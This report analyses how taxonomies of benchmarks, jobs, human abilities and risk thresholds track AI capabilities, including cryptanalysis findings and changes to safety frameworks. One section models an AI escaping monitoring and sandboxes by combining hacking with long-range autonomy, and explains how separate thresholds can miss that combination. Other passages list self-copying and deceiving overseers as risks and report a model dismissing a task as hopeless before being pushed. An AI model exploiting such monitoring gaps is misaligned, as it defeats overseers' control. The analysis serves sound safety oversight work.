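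This is a good reply when the purpose is reporting. If a model repeats 20 digits and most people manage about 7, the comparison is accurate even if the model merely copied the digits. A government can use such comparisons to explain to the public what AI can do, and can repeat the tasks every year to track progress. The categories also remind testers to look at abilities they might otherwise neglect, such as social cognition. For these purposes, a list of human abilities needs clear labels and a stable set of tasks, and measurement invariance matters much less. Comparisons with people stop showing progress once systems outperform everyone, which is why the OECD may extend its scales to things that people can't do at all.

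The reply fails when a monitor wants to draw conclusions about untested tasks. An employer might see that a system outperforms 90% of adults on memory tasks and trust it to remember a client's instructions for a month. That would be reasonable for a person with the same score, but a system that did well only because the material was in its context window might forget everything by the next day. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* makes this kind of prediction itself when it says a system with a serious weakness in one faculty will probably fail at some real-world tasks that most people can do. Describing the faculties by their results doesn't support that prediction, which needs evidence like ADeLe's that scores in a category predict success on new tasks.

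Such evidence matters even more for safety decisions. Suppose a developer wants to rule out that a model could plan a long cyberattack, and the model does badly on planning puzzles designed for people. The low score would be reassuring if the puzzles measured planning in the same way in models as in people. But the model might be able to attack a network by trying thousands of options and keeping whatever works, which would take little of the foresight that the puzzles measure, so the developer would have to test the model on the attack itself.

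## Which advances fall between categories

A developer can test a model on a particular attack only if somebody has thought of that attack. Recent events are a good check on the four approaches, because a monitor can see which category an advance would have fallen into under each approach and whether it would have triggered an alarm.

### Codebreaking

Encryption can fail because programmers made mistakes implementing the algorithm, or because the algorithm's mathematics has a flaw. A developer can usually fix a coding mistake with an update, but a mathematical flaw affects every product that uses the algorithm, and replacing an algorithm takes years.

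When Anthropic launched Claude Mythos Preview, the model had already found coding mistakes in several major encryption libraries. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported in July that the model could also find mathematical flaws in cryptographic schemes. It had found an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme that was designed to withstand quantum computers and that the US standards agency NIST was considering. Experts had reviewed HAWK for two years. The model needed about 60 hours and $100,000 in usage fees, and the researcher who worked with it was not an expert in this branch of cryptography. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack reduced the expected work of recovering a secret key from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. No product used HAWK, so the attack put nobody in danger.

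A more serious announcement followed on December 5, when Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that they had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics underlying some of the cryptography that protects the internet today (Anthropic, 2026). According to the companies, the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect NIST's newer post-quantum standards.

| Approach | Where the advance belongs | What a monitor would probably have seen |
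|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | Mathematics or cybersecurity | Rising scores in both, mostly without tests on modern algorithms |
| Work tasks | Mathematicians or security analysts | Very little, because few people do this work |
| Human abilities | Mathematics and reasoning | Nothing, if the scale ends at human level |
| Routes to severe harm | Cyberattacks | No threshold crossed until someone could use the flaw |

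*CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran et al., 2026) places codebreaking at the intersection of mathematics and cybersecurity. Earlier tests mostly used simple ciphers, including one already breakable in the 19th century, or puzzles with deliberately planted flaws, like those in CyBench, the only hacking benchmark in Stanford HAI's chapter. The new benchmark has 191 tasks, mostly based on algorithms from NIST competitions. Five models each broke 65% to 86% of the 49 algorithms with known practical attacks. They also each broke 6 to 12 of the other 142 at full strength, although the researchers had found no published practical attack on any of those.

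The benchmark came out on July 20, eight days before the HAWK announcement (The Hacker News, 2026). But Anthropic had told HAWK's designers about the attack in June, so the ability existed before the public test for it was released.

Lists of human abilities would have shown even less of the advance. *A Definition of AGI* already gave GPT-5 full marks for mathematics, so a later model could find flaws that experts had missed and still get the same score. An occupational list would probably put the work under mathematicians, and so few people hold that job that the advance would barely change a score weighted by total pay.

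Safety frameworks, the obvious place for an alarm, are worded mainly around software and operations. Both of OpenAI's thresholds concern automated attacks and the exploitation of flaws, and even at High the flaws must be "operationally relevant". The HAWK attack met neither threshold, because nobody relied on HAWK. The December weaknesses concern systems in use, but nobody can yet exploit them in practice, so they do not count as working exploits. Google's critical level fits better because it refers to help with high-impact attacks of any kind, but it also applies only once the help is enough to add to expected harm.

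OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) excluded the discovery of flaws from its lowest level of cyber risk, on the grounds that harm comes from building and using an exploit. That is sensible for a bug in one program, but as Fluri and colleagues point out, a break in an algorithm undermines every system built on it at once. The discovery itself is then serious, because defenders have to start replacing the algorithm before a practical attack exists.

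At least one cyber taxonomy did mention the ability. *Offensive Cyber Capabilities Analysis*, from the AI testing company Irregular, lists breaking common encryption among a few "strengths" that would greatly help an attacker. This list is separate from the main capabilities, for which Irregular gives sub-skills and example tests.

The companies' researchers still examined cryptography, even though the published thresholds don't mention it. Both companies say they test models' cryptographic ability before release, and they found the December weaknesses while testing unreleased models. But because they are withholding their methods and the exact dates, outsiders can't judge whether routine tests would have been enough.

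The published ratings were little help to outsiders either. Astra was already at Critical, the top of OpenAI's scale, so a further advance in codebreaking could not have raised its rating. Both companies are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping with new attacks on widely used cryptography, which suggests their existing cyber safeguards did not fully cover such attacks.

### Abilities that are dangerous together

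OpenAI warns in its 2025 framework about models that combine strong hacking skills with long-range autonomy. Such a model could get past the monitoring and sandboxes (isolated environments that limit what software can reach) that OpenAI relies on to control all its other risks. A model with only one of these abilities would be much less likely to do this.

Suppose a model must hack a barrier and finish a long operation without help to escape. If the two are independent, its chance of escaping is the product of their probabilities. Its developer sets a separate threshold of 80% for each ability.

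| Model | Can hack the barrier | Can finish a long operation | Can do both | Threshold crossed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 10% | 9% | Hacking |
| B | 70% | 70% | 49% | None |
| C | 10% | 90% | 9% | Autonomy |

Model B is more than five times as likely to succeed as either of the others, yet it is the only one that raises no alarm.

The developer could lower the thresholds. To catch every model with at least a 40% chance of success, it would have to set both at about 63%, the square root of 0.4. But a model that scored 65% for hacking and had no autonomy would then trigger an alarm, although it had no chance of escaping.

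OpenAI acknowledged in its 2023 framework that its risk categories were likely to interact. The framework's commitments took effect when any one category became more dangerous, which OpenAI described as erring on the side of safety. This rule works for models A and C but not for model B.

In the 2025 version, only cyber ability has a threshold, because long-range autonomy is a Research Category. A critical review, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, found it unclear whether High cyber ability alone would require safeguards against a misaligned model, or only when combined with autonomy. The review also found it unclear when OpenAI would measure autonomy.

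OpenAI's later *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cites both the model's cyber capabilities and its ability to act autonomously as reasons for safeguards on internal use. But Astra had reached Critical, which requires safeguards during development anyway, so this doesn't show how OpenAI would treat a model like B.

The break-in at Hugging Face in July is a closer match, because OpenAI had not yet rated any model above High for cybersecurity. OpenAI's monitoring concentrated on the uses and training runs it considered riskiest. The company explained in August that it had not monitored every run in which a model used tools. It now monitors all training and testing in which models use tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. The High rating had signaled a risk in February, but the safeguards that followed apparently left gaps where a skilled model could act on its own.

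Averaging benchmark scores would work somewhat better than using separate thresholds, since it gives model B 70% and the other two 50%. But it would also give 50% to a model that was perfect at hacking and had no autonomy. Lists of human abilities include planning but have no category for hacking. Irregular's cyber taxonomy covers hacking but leaves out planning because other fields need it too, although Irregular watches for planning ability during its tests. Occupational categories have an advantage because real jobs combine skills, but GDPval dropped the group that contains penetration testers, the most relevant job.

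### Categories that change

An advance can also go untracked when a developer changes its categories while the ability is growing. OpenAI's first framework tracked cybersecurity, CBRN weapons, persuasion and model autonomy. In April 2025, the company split autonomy into three parts, moved nuclear and radiological weapons to the Research Categories, and dropped persuasion.

| Ability | December 2023 | April 2025 |
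|---|---|---|
| Automating AI research | Part of model autonomy | Tracked |
| Surviving and copying itself | Part of model autonomy | Research Category |
| Acting for long periods without direction | Part of model autonomy | Research Category |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Part of CBRN | Research Category |
| Deceiving overseers | Part of persuasion | Part of a Research Category (undermining safeguards) |
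| Tricking people to gain access to systems | Part of persuasion | Part of a Research Category (long-range autonomy) |
| Changing people's political views | Part of persuasion | Left out |

OpenAI separated self-improvement from the rest of autonomy, saying that a rapid, hard-to-track acceleration in AI research was a distinct danger that needed its own tests. It considered the threat models for the other two parts of autonomy too immature for a Tracked Category. For nuclear weapons, it cited classified information and scarce materials.

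The new categories are more precise, but several abilities lost their thresholds. In 2023, a model that could profitably survive and copy itself online with minimal instructions counted as Critical, and OpenAI had committed not to develop such a model further unless safeguards reduced the risk. Since 2025, the same ability has not met any threshold. OpenAI says it could make this ability a Tracked Category but does not specify what would trigger the change.

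Persuasion caused the most argument. OpenAI said that many of the risks from persuasion need society-wide solutions, and that it already prohibits political manipulation and investigates misuse. It also said that persuasion does not fit the framework's criteria, which focus on a specific definition of severe harm.

OpenAI used almost the same definition in 2023 and still tracked persuasion, warning that a highly persuasive model could "dramatically affect elections". The definition alone therefore can't explain the change. The new requirement that a Tracked Category be measurable may explain it better.

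*OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) collected experts' reactions. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, thought the change was a mistake because language models were becoming more persuasive. Courtney Radsch, a researcher on AI ethics, objected that it ignored context, since persuasion could be especially dangerous to children or to people in authoritarian states. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried that companies might play down risks just as AI systems came close to posing them.

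The timing gives Bogen's concern some support, though it doesn't show why OpenAI made the change. According to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025), recent OpenAI models had already reached "medium" for persuasion. Under the 2023 rules, OpenAI could release a model only if its risk was medium or lower after safeguards, so a rating one level higher might have delayed a release.

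A safety researcher from outside OpenAI defended the decision, telling Goldman and Kahn that persuasion is difficult to test before release and less clear-cut than help with weapons or cyberattacks. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* also supported the removal, despite some worry about manipulation and deception.

These are good reasons to remove a threshold, but weaker reasons to stop measuring. OpenAI said it would continue to study persuasion, but it stopped specifically evaluating new models for it. Outsiders therefore lost a series of ratings that had begun to rise.

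The law led OpenAI to restore manipulation as a category in May 2026, in the Frontier Governance Framework it wrote for regulators. In that document, OpenAI estimates the likelihood and severity of the other three risks and sets tiers for each, but does neither for manipulation. It describes its approach to manipulation as still at an early stage and prefers monitoring after release to testing before it.

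A monitor that used a different list, of either cognitive faculties or occupations, could have covered persuasion. Google DeepMind's list of faculties includes persuasion under social cognition, and many occupations, such as sales and law, depend on it. Either list would show that models were becoming more persuasive, but neither sets a level at which somebody should act.

### Harms below the threshold

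Eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, after Florida sued in June, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). They allege that OpenAI falsely presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions, among other harms. OpenAI says that its protections for different age groups lead the industry and that it wants to work with the states on policies for all companies.

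Even if the allegations are true, harms to individual users would not normally meet the severity requirement in the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI says that its other safety work covers less severe harms, and that a high bar keeps attention on the worst dangers. Astra's system card partly supports this. In a separate section from the Preparedness results, OpenAI reports tests of how the model handles self-harm and, for users under 18, emotional reliance. Astra did better than its predecessor on both. But these tests have no High or Critical thresholds, so a bad result would not trigger the framework's safeguards.

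A severity threshold can also miss harm that builds up one person at a time. If a chatbot with 500 million users seriously harmed 1 in 100,000 of them, it would harm 5,000 people. That is enough to meet the number in OpenAI's definition, but no single conversation would look like a catastrophe. The numerical limits in OpenAI's legal document refer to deaths or losses from a single incident, so these cases would not be added together.

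The other approaches would do no better. Few benchmarks cover months of conversation with a vulnerable person, and O\*NET has no close equivalent of friendship. A model that became better at understanding people would score higher on social cognition, and this would look like progress even if the same skill made the model more convincing when it encouraged a delusion.

Part of the reason is that encouraging a delusion is mainly a tendency, not a capability. Someone who tracks only capabilities can reasonably leave it to others, but should make sure that someone is watching for it. Complaints and records of real conversations are probably better evidence of it than any capability test.

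### Ways to close the gaps

A monitor can assign someone to read what falls into its residual category. In its 2023 framework, OpenAI called its list "almost certainly not exhaustive" and promised a continuous search for "unknown unknowns". According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI ignored this promise. A more specific promise, such as reading a random sample of uncategorised conversations every month, would be easier to check. If a new kind of use makes up 1% of these conversations, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one example. If it makes up 0.1%, the chance is only 26%.

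Regularly reading conversations might reveal that chatbots were encouraging delusions, since many of those conversations wouldn't match any work task. It would be a poor way to discover codebreaking, because few users attempt it and most readers couldn't assess it. Two Anthropic researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that another cryptographic result from Mythos Preview was correct.

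Combinations are harder to cover because there are so many. OpenAI's eight Tracked and Research Categories form 28 pairs and 56 groups of three. A developer could test two abilities together once both came fairly close to their thresholds. In the earlier example, a trigger at 60% for both would flag only model B. To use this trigger, OpenAI would have to measure autonomy regularly and set a threshold for it. Alternatively, it could have models attempt a complete simulated escape, which would measure the 49% directly without anyone listing the abilities involved.

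Open-ended probing has the best record in these cases, since it uncovered the HAWK attack. A benchmark with a standard prompt might well have missed the other cryptographic result. An Anthropic researcher asked Mythos Preview to improve on known attacks against a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. At first the model dismissed the problem as hopeless and made no serious attempt. After several messages urging it to look for new ideas, it worked for days and found an attack 200 to 800 times as fast as the previous best. The attack does not affect the full cipher.

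The AES project cost about $100,000 too. At that price, one project for each of O\*NET's 41 work activities would cost about $4.1 million, which a large developer could easily afford. Checking the results would be harder. If each project's results took two people a month to check, all 41 would take nearly seven person-years.

Probing also depends on where people choose to look, and an unsuccessful search proves little. Its findings are more useful once someone turns them into a regular test, as Anthropic and its academic partners did with their codebreaking benchmark. Practical attacks in that benchmark can be checked by running them, but, as Fluri and colleagues acknowledge, this doesn't work for theoretical attacks that are too slow to run, such as the one on AES.

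Monitors also need rules for when to add a category. OpenAI promises to review its legal framework at least once a year, taking new capabilities and incidents into account, and to publish material changes within 30 days. An annual review could easily be too slow, since just over four months separated the HAWK announcement from the joint statement in December.

A rule tied to events would work faster. For example, a monitor could open a provisional category whenever a model finds something that specialists had missed and that could affect people outside their field. The HAWK attack would have qualified. The monitor could then have set a threshold for weaknesses in algorithms already in use, months before the companies announced that they had found some. In July, Anthropic was already asking how researchers should respond to such a discovery. The rule would also produce false alarms, so each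 provisional category would need an owner and an expiry date that can be extended. Otherwise, the list would soon be too long to test properly.

Developers should also take care when closing a category, for example by running the old tests for another year, publishing the results and explaining where each part of the category has gone. If OpenAI had done this when it removed the persuasion threshold in 2025, outsiders could still have seen whether its models had risen above "medium". A company can abandon a rule it sets for itself, so rules about closing categories would be more dependable if they came from a regulator.

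## Using several classifications together

Every list of domains has gaps, but two lists rarely have all the same ones. A monitor can find more of these gaps by labelling each test under several taxonomies, which takes much less work than writing tests. The 43 benchmarks that Wang and colleagues sorted reach 85% of O\*NET's work activities but only 57% of its job families, so a monitor who used both sets of labels would notice missing subjects that the activity labels alone don't show.

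Every consecutive group of four among the twelve imaginary tasks has a test, but a second set of labels, for how easily someone can check the answer, shows that all four tests are in the easiest column.

| Tasks | Easy to check | Harder to check | Hardest to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 1, 2 (both tested) | 3, 4 | None |
| 5 to 8 | 5 (tested) | 6, 7 | 8 |
| 9 to 12 | 9 (tested) | None | 10, 11, 12 |

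This table is a matrix, with one cell for each combination of categories from two taxonomies. Seven of the nine cells contain a task, and three of those seven have a test, so coverage is 43%, or 33% if the monitor also counts the two cells without tasks. The other way to combine taxonomies is a crosswalk, which links the categories of one to those of another so that a monitor can translate results between them.

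### A crosswalk from abilities to jobs

In May 2026, the OECD (2026) published *The OECD AI exposure measure*, which links its nine ability scales to occupations. The plan, in the OECD's *Policy use cases for the AI Capability Indicators*, had four steps:

1. Experts rate AI on each scale, from level 1 to level 5.
2. People who know the jobs judge which level each occupation or task in a sample requires.
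3. Researchers use AI and statistical methods to extend those judgments to the rest of O\*NET and to ESCO, a European classification of skills and occupations.
4. They calculate the gap between the level that the work requires and the level that AI has reached.

The OECD gives tentative requirements for one of teachers' O\*NET tasks, adapting methods and materials to students' varying needs. The table compares these requirements with the OECD's ratings of AI from November 2024.

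| Scale | Level the task requires | AI's level | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Social interaction | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Problem solving | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| **Total** | | | **7** |

The simplest formula for the total is:

gap = sum over all scales of (level required − AI's level), counting zero where AI already meets the requirement

Counting zero matters because spare ability on one scale can't make up for a shortage on another. A system with perfect language skills would still lack the social skills for this task. The OECD's index may combine the shortfalls differently, and it describes whole occupations. Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities* reports that the OECD will analyze single tasks later.

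The index covers about 900 occupations, according to InvestmentNews' *OECD maps AI’s biggest job risks but LPL’s chief economist sees potential* (2026). Office and administrative jobs have the smallest gap, at 0.8, followed by production at 2.0, food preparation at 2.5 and sales at 2.6. Legal and educational jobs are both at 5.8, and community and social service jobs are at 6.4. If AI improved by one level on the cognitive scales, exposure would spread to computing, mathematics, business and finance.

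The extra level for computing jobs is odd, since software development was already one of the main uses of Claude in 2025. The likely cause is the ratings at the start of the chain, because the index probably still uses those from November 2024, which put problem solving at level 2. This is easy to fix, because once experts revise the nine ratings, the OECD can recalculate the gaps for all 900 occupations without asking anyone about the jobs again.

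### Why put abilities in the middle

In *Measuring the occupational impact of AI* (2021), Songül Tolan and colleagues built an earlier three-layer model that links work tasks to 14 cognitive abilities, and those abilities to AI benchmarks.

Because the model has a middle layer of 14 abilities, linking a new benchmark to tasks takes 14 judgments instead of one for each of O\*NET's 18,796 task statements. The model can also cover tasks that no benchmark resembles.

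The benchmark results behind the 2021 model predate ChatGPT, but newer studies have kept the structure and replaced the data. *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026) uses the 52 abilities that O\*NET rates for each occupation. It estimates AI's level of each ability from published benchmarks, such as MMLU and SWE-bench, and from companies' reports of using AI. It then raises the score for tasks that resemble the benchmarks, such as data entry, and lowers it for physical or interpersonal work. This adjustment probably makes the scores more realistic, but it also makes them depend partly on the researchers' prior view of what AI does well.

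Jonathan Prunty and colleagues, in *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks*, replaced the data on both AI systems and work. They rated the demands of each benchmark question on 18 capabilities, much as ADeLe does, and inferred each system's abilities from the questions it could answer. They also asked 410 employees in six fields how important each capability is to their work. They argue that employees are good judges of what their work requires, though poor judges of what AI can do, and that work requirements also change more slowly than AI capabilities.

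However, an ability's importance to a job is different from the level the job requires. Suppose a job depends 90% on writing and 10% on remembering clients from week to week. A system that writes perfectly but remembers no clients would score 90%, even if no client would tolerate it. Subtracting levels, as the OECD does, would show the missing memory as a shortfall. Prunty and colleagues acknowledge that their scores don't show whether a system meets a minimum level, and recommend using the scores to choose what to try out first.

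### How errors add up along a chain

A crosswalk's reliability depends on every link. If each of three links is right 80% of the time and the errors are independent, all three are right only 51% of the time. Correlations shrink in the same way, so three links with correlations of 0.8 can leave a correlation of about 0.5 between a benchmark score and performance in a job.

Even routine steps in combining classifications lose information. *The atomic structure of work* (2026) takes ratings of how far AI could help with each O\*NET task and averages them for each detailed work activity. An activity with one task rated 1 and another rated 0 gets the same 0.5 as an activity with two tasks rated 0.5. To compare its results with an older table of 702 occupations, the study shortens O\*NET's job codes and averages the values for jobs that now share a code. Only 618 codes matched. Researchers outside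 the United States often also need to link O\*NET to another classification, because few countries have a database as detailed. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes how some researchers use language models to match American job descriptions to other classifications.

Suppose each judgment of what an occupation requires has a standard error of half a level, and AI falls short on all nine scales. The total gap then has a standard error of 1.5 levels (0.5 × √9), and the difference between two occupations' gaps has a standard error of 2.1. A monitor couldn't tell an occupation with a gap of 2.0 from one with a gap of 2.6, but could probably distinguish 0.8 from 5.8. The OECD's figures for groups of occupations should be steadier, because random errors partly cancel out in an average.

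Averaging over many occupations doesn't cancel systematic errors. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) compared a national survey of workers with measures that sort chatbot conversations into work activities, and found that those measures assign too many chats to generic activities that span many occupations. Each further link between classifications passes this error on, so occupations that do a lot of generic work will look more affected by AI than they are.

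One check is to compare a chain with a measure built another way. *Execution and Evaluation* (2026) scores how much of each occupation AI could do and compares the scores with Anthropic's record of actual use. The correlation is 0.60 across all matched occupations and 0.48 among cognitive ones. Some of the disagreement reflects a real difference, since people don't use AI for everything it can do, so a monitor should not treat the two measures as interchangeable.

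### What a matrix can show

Two separate lists can both miss a weakness that a matrix reveals. Suppose a model gets these scores on four equally large sets of questions:

| | Recall | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 80% | 40% | 60% |
| Law | 40% | 80% | 60% |
| **Average** | **60%** | **60%** | **60%** |

A monitor who averaged results separately by subject and by ability would get 60% each time. Only the scores for each combination of subject and ability show that the model reasons badly about medicine and recalls little law.

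*ReLE* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this design to test Chinese-language models. (This is not the Fang team that sorted conference papers.) Its matrix crosses six subject areas with four abilities: retrieving knowledge, reasoning, following instructions and open-ended writing. For example, a mathematics question from China's university entrance exam goes under education and reasoning, and a question on medical ethics goes under healthcare and knowledge.

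Only one of the matrix's 24 cells is empty, the one for open-ended writing with agents and tools, although the study calls the matrix "inherently sparse". The other cells hold very different numbers of questions, such as 21,450 for reasoning in science and education and 887 for open-ended writing about law. Ease of scoring may also have shaped the matrix, since open-ended writing accounts for only 8% of all questions and the system scores 68% of its tasks by exact matching or similar checks. The cells add up to 175,971 questions, 15% fewer than the study's reported total of 207,843.

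A matrix is worth building only if results in one cell don't closely predict results in the others. Fang, Li and colleagues divide their tests more finely, into 22 dimensions, and report an average correlation of only 0.26 between them across 304 models. Zhu found an average correlation of 0.79 between twelve benchmarks, in which case a matrix would add much less information. The two studies used different tests and models, and random error in the scores could partly explain the 0.26 figure.

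### The cost of a full matrix

The number of cells is the product of the number of categories on each axis, so it grows quickly. *AgentOmnia* (2026), from a team at Huawei Cloud, describes a taxonomy for training and testing AI agents with three axes:

- **Domain:** where the task arises, with 354 fine categories drawn from consumer apps, industries and office work.
- **Capability:** what the agent must do, with ten categories such as planning, using tools and analysing data.
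- **Difficulty:** what makes the task hard, with eight factors such as an ambiguous request or conflicting sources.

Fully crossing these gives 354 × 10 × 8 = 28,320 cells. A monitor with 30 test items in each cell would need 849,600 items, and the margin of error for each cell would be up to 18 percentage points. If an expert needed an hour to grade each answer, grading a single model would take about 425 working years.

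The team's own test, *OmniaBench* (2026), is far smaller, with 1,431 tasks, or about four for each fine domain. If each task belonged to one cell, the test could cover at most 5% of the matrix, but tasks have several labels. A task that needs three capabilities and has two difficulty factors belongs to six cells, and if all tasks were like that, coverage could reach 30%. But when an agent fails such a task, the monitor can't tell which of the six combinations was the cause.

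Testing each model on only a sample of the questions can reduce the cost of running tests, though someone still has to write the questions. Fang, Li and colleagues first give each model a sample of 5% of the questions in each dimension, then ask more questions where its results vary most. If two dimensions have equal weight and cost, one in which the model gets half the answers right needs about 2.3 times as many questions as one in which it gets 95% right. They estimate that this method reduced the cost of testing 304 models from $69,000 to $20,700. In a check on 50 models, the rankings had a correlation of 0.96 with those from the full set of questions.

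### Filling only some of the cells

When classifications are combined into a grid, the usual approach is to fill only the cells that seem to matter. Fang, Li and colleagues leave out combinations that make little sense. *AgentOmnia* is stricter and keeps a fine-grained domain only if the team can simulate it, with records to change, rules to follow and actions to take. This makes every domain testable, but it excludes hard-to-simulate work before anyone counts the cells, so that work never appears as a gap.

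A monitor could also test every pair of categories without testing every combination of three. For *AgentOmnia*'s axes, 3,540 well-chosen cells cover every pairing of domain and capability, domain and difficulty, and capability and difficulty. At 30 items per cell, that is 106,200 items, an eighth of the number needed to test every combination.

All these shortcuts rely on predicting the untested cells from the tested ones. The simplest prediction for a two-way matrix is:

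score in a cell = average for its row + average for its column − overall average

For the medicine and law example, this gives 60% in every cell, although the true scores are 40% and 80%. The prediction works when a model's score depends separately on its strength in the subject and its strength in the ability, with no additional effect from the combination. Jagged profiles are a good reason to doubt that. A sensible precaution is to test a few randomly chosen cells from those that are supposedly unimportant and compare the results with the predictions. A matrix of subjects and abilities would have had a cell for codebreaking, but it would have provided a warning only if somebody had filled it with suitable tests.

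### Taxonomies with the same blind spot

Using several taxonomies helps much less if they come from the same sources. Suppose each of three taxonomies has a 20% chance of missing a new ability. The chance that all three miss it is less than 1% if they are independent, but still 20% if they all copy one source.

*AgentOmnia*'s three axes are less independent than they look because they share some origins. The team drew many of its business and office domains from GDPval, based its capabilities partly on existing agent benchmarks, and found its difficulty factors in its own earlier data. An ability that no current product, job or benchmark uses would probably be missing from all three axes.

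Developers can also turn a taxonomy into a training plan. *AgentOmnia* describes a process that finds where in the taxonomy a model fails and generates new training tasks for those areas. The team's trained model gained 28 percentage points on the hard part of *OmniaBench*, which uses the same taxonomy. The published averages imply a gain of about 16 points on three other public tests. The tests differ in difficulty, which may explain part of the difference, but a monitor who used only the developer's taxonomy might overestimate the model's progress.

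It is best to combine taxonomies that started from different questions, such as one based on jobs, one on human abilities and one on harms. One taxonomy can then include an ability that another drops. For example, persuasion stayed on lists of human abilities and occupations after OpenAI stopped tracking it. But all three kinds of list describe what people already do, think or fear, so each additional list adds less protection against an entirely new ability.

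### Choosing the most flattering figure

A monitor with several taxonomies can calculate coverage under each and publish only the highest figure. For GDPval's public tasks, it would report 59% and leave out the 1% figure.

Choosing weights creates the same temptation. Fang, Li and colleagues ranked 304 models under three sets of weights, which favoured general, professional or reasoning ability. Gemini 3 Pro came first under one set and 12th under another, and 65% of models moved by at least ten places. The average move was 11.4 places, less than 4% of the list, so the choice of weights would rarely make a weak model look strong, but it could easily change which company can claim to have the best model.

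The standard remedy is to fix the choices before seeing any results. A monitor can publish its taxonomies, their weights, the rule for assigning tests to categories and the number of tests a category needs to count as covered. All four are necessary, because changing only the required number of tests lowered coverage from 77% to 8% in the study by Prandi and colleagues. The monitor should then report the figure for every published taxonomy, including the lowest.

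A fixed list of categories makes it harder to add one when something unexpected happens. A monitor can handle this by keeping the main list unchanged for a set period, such as a year, and reporting provisional categories in a separate table.

A developer could still choose in advance a set of taxonomies that makes its results look good, so outsiders need a way to try others. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) offers a useful example from research on jobs. It counts a task as exposed if AI could at least halve the time it takes without loss of quality. Readers can trace each occupation's score back to its component tasks. The paper also publishes a version of the index without the final calibration, so readers can see how much calibration changes the scores. If monitors similarly released the labels and results for each test item, anyone could recalculate coverage under a taxonomy the monitors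 had left out. For dangerous capabilities, where publishing the items might help an attacker, a regulator or outside auditor could do the recalculation privately.
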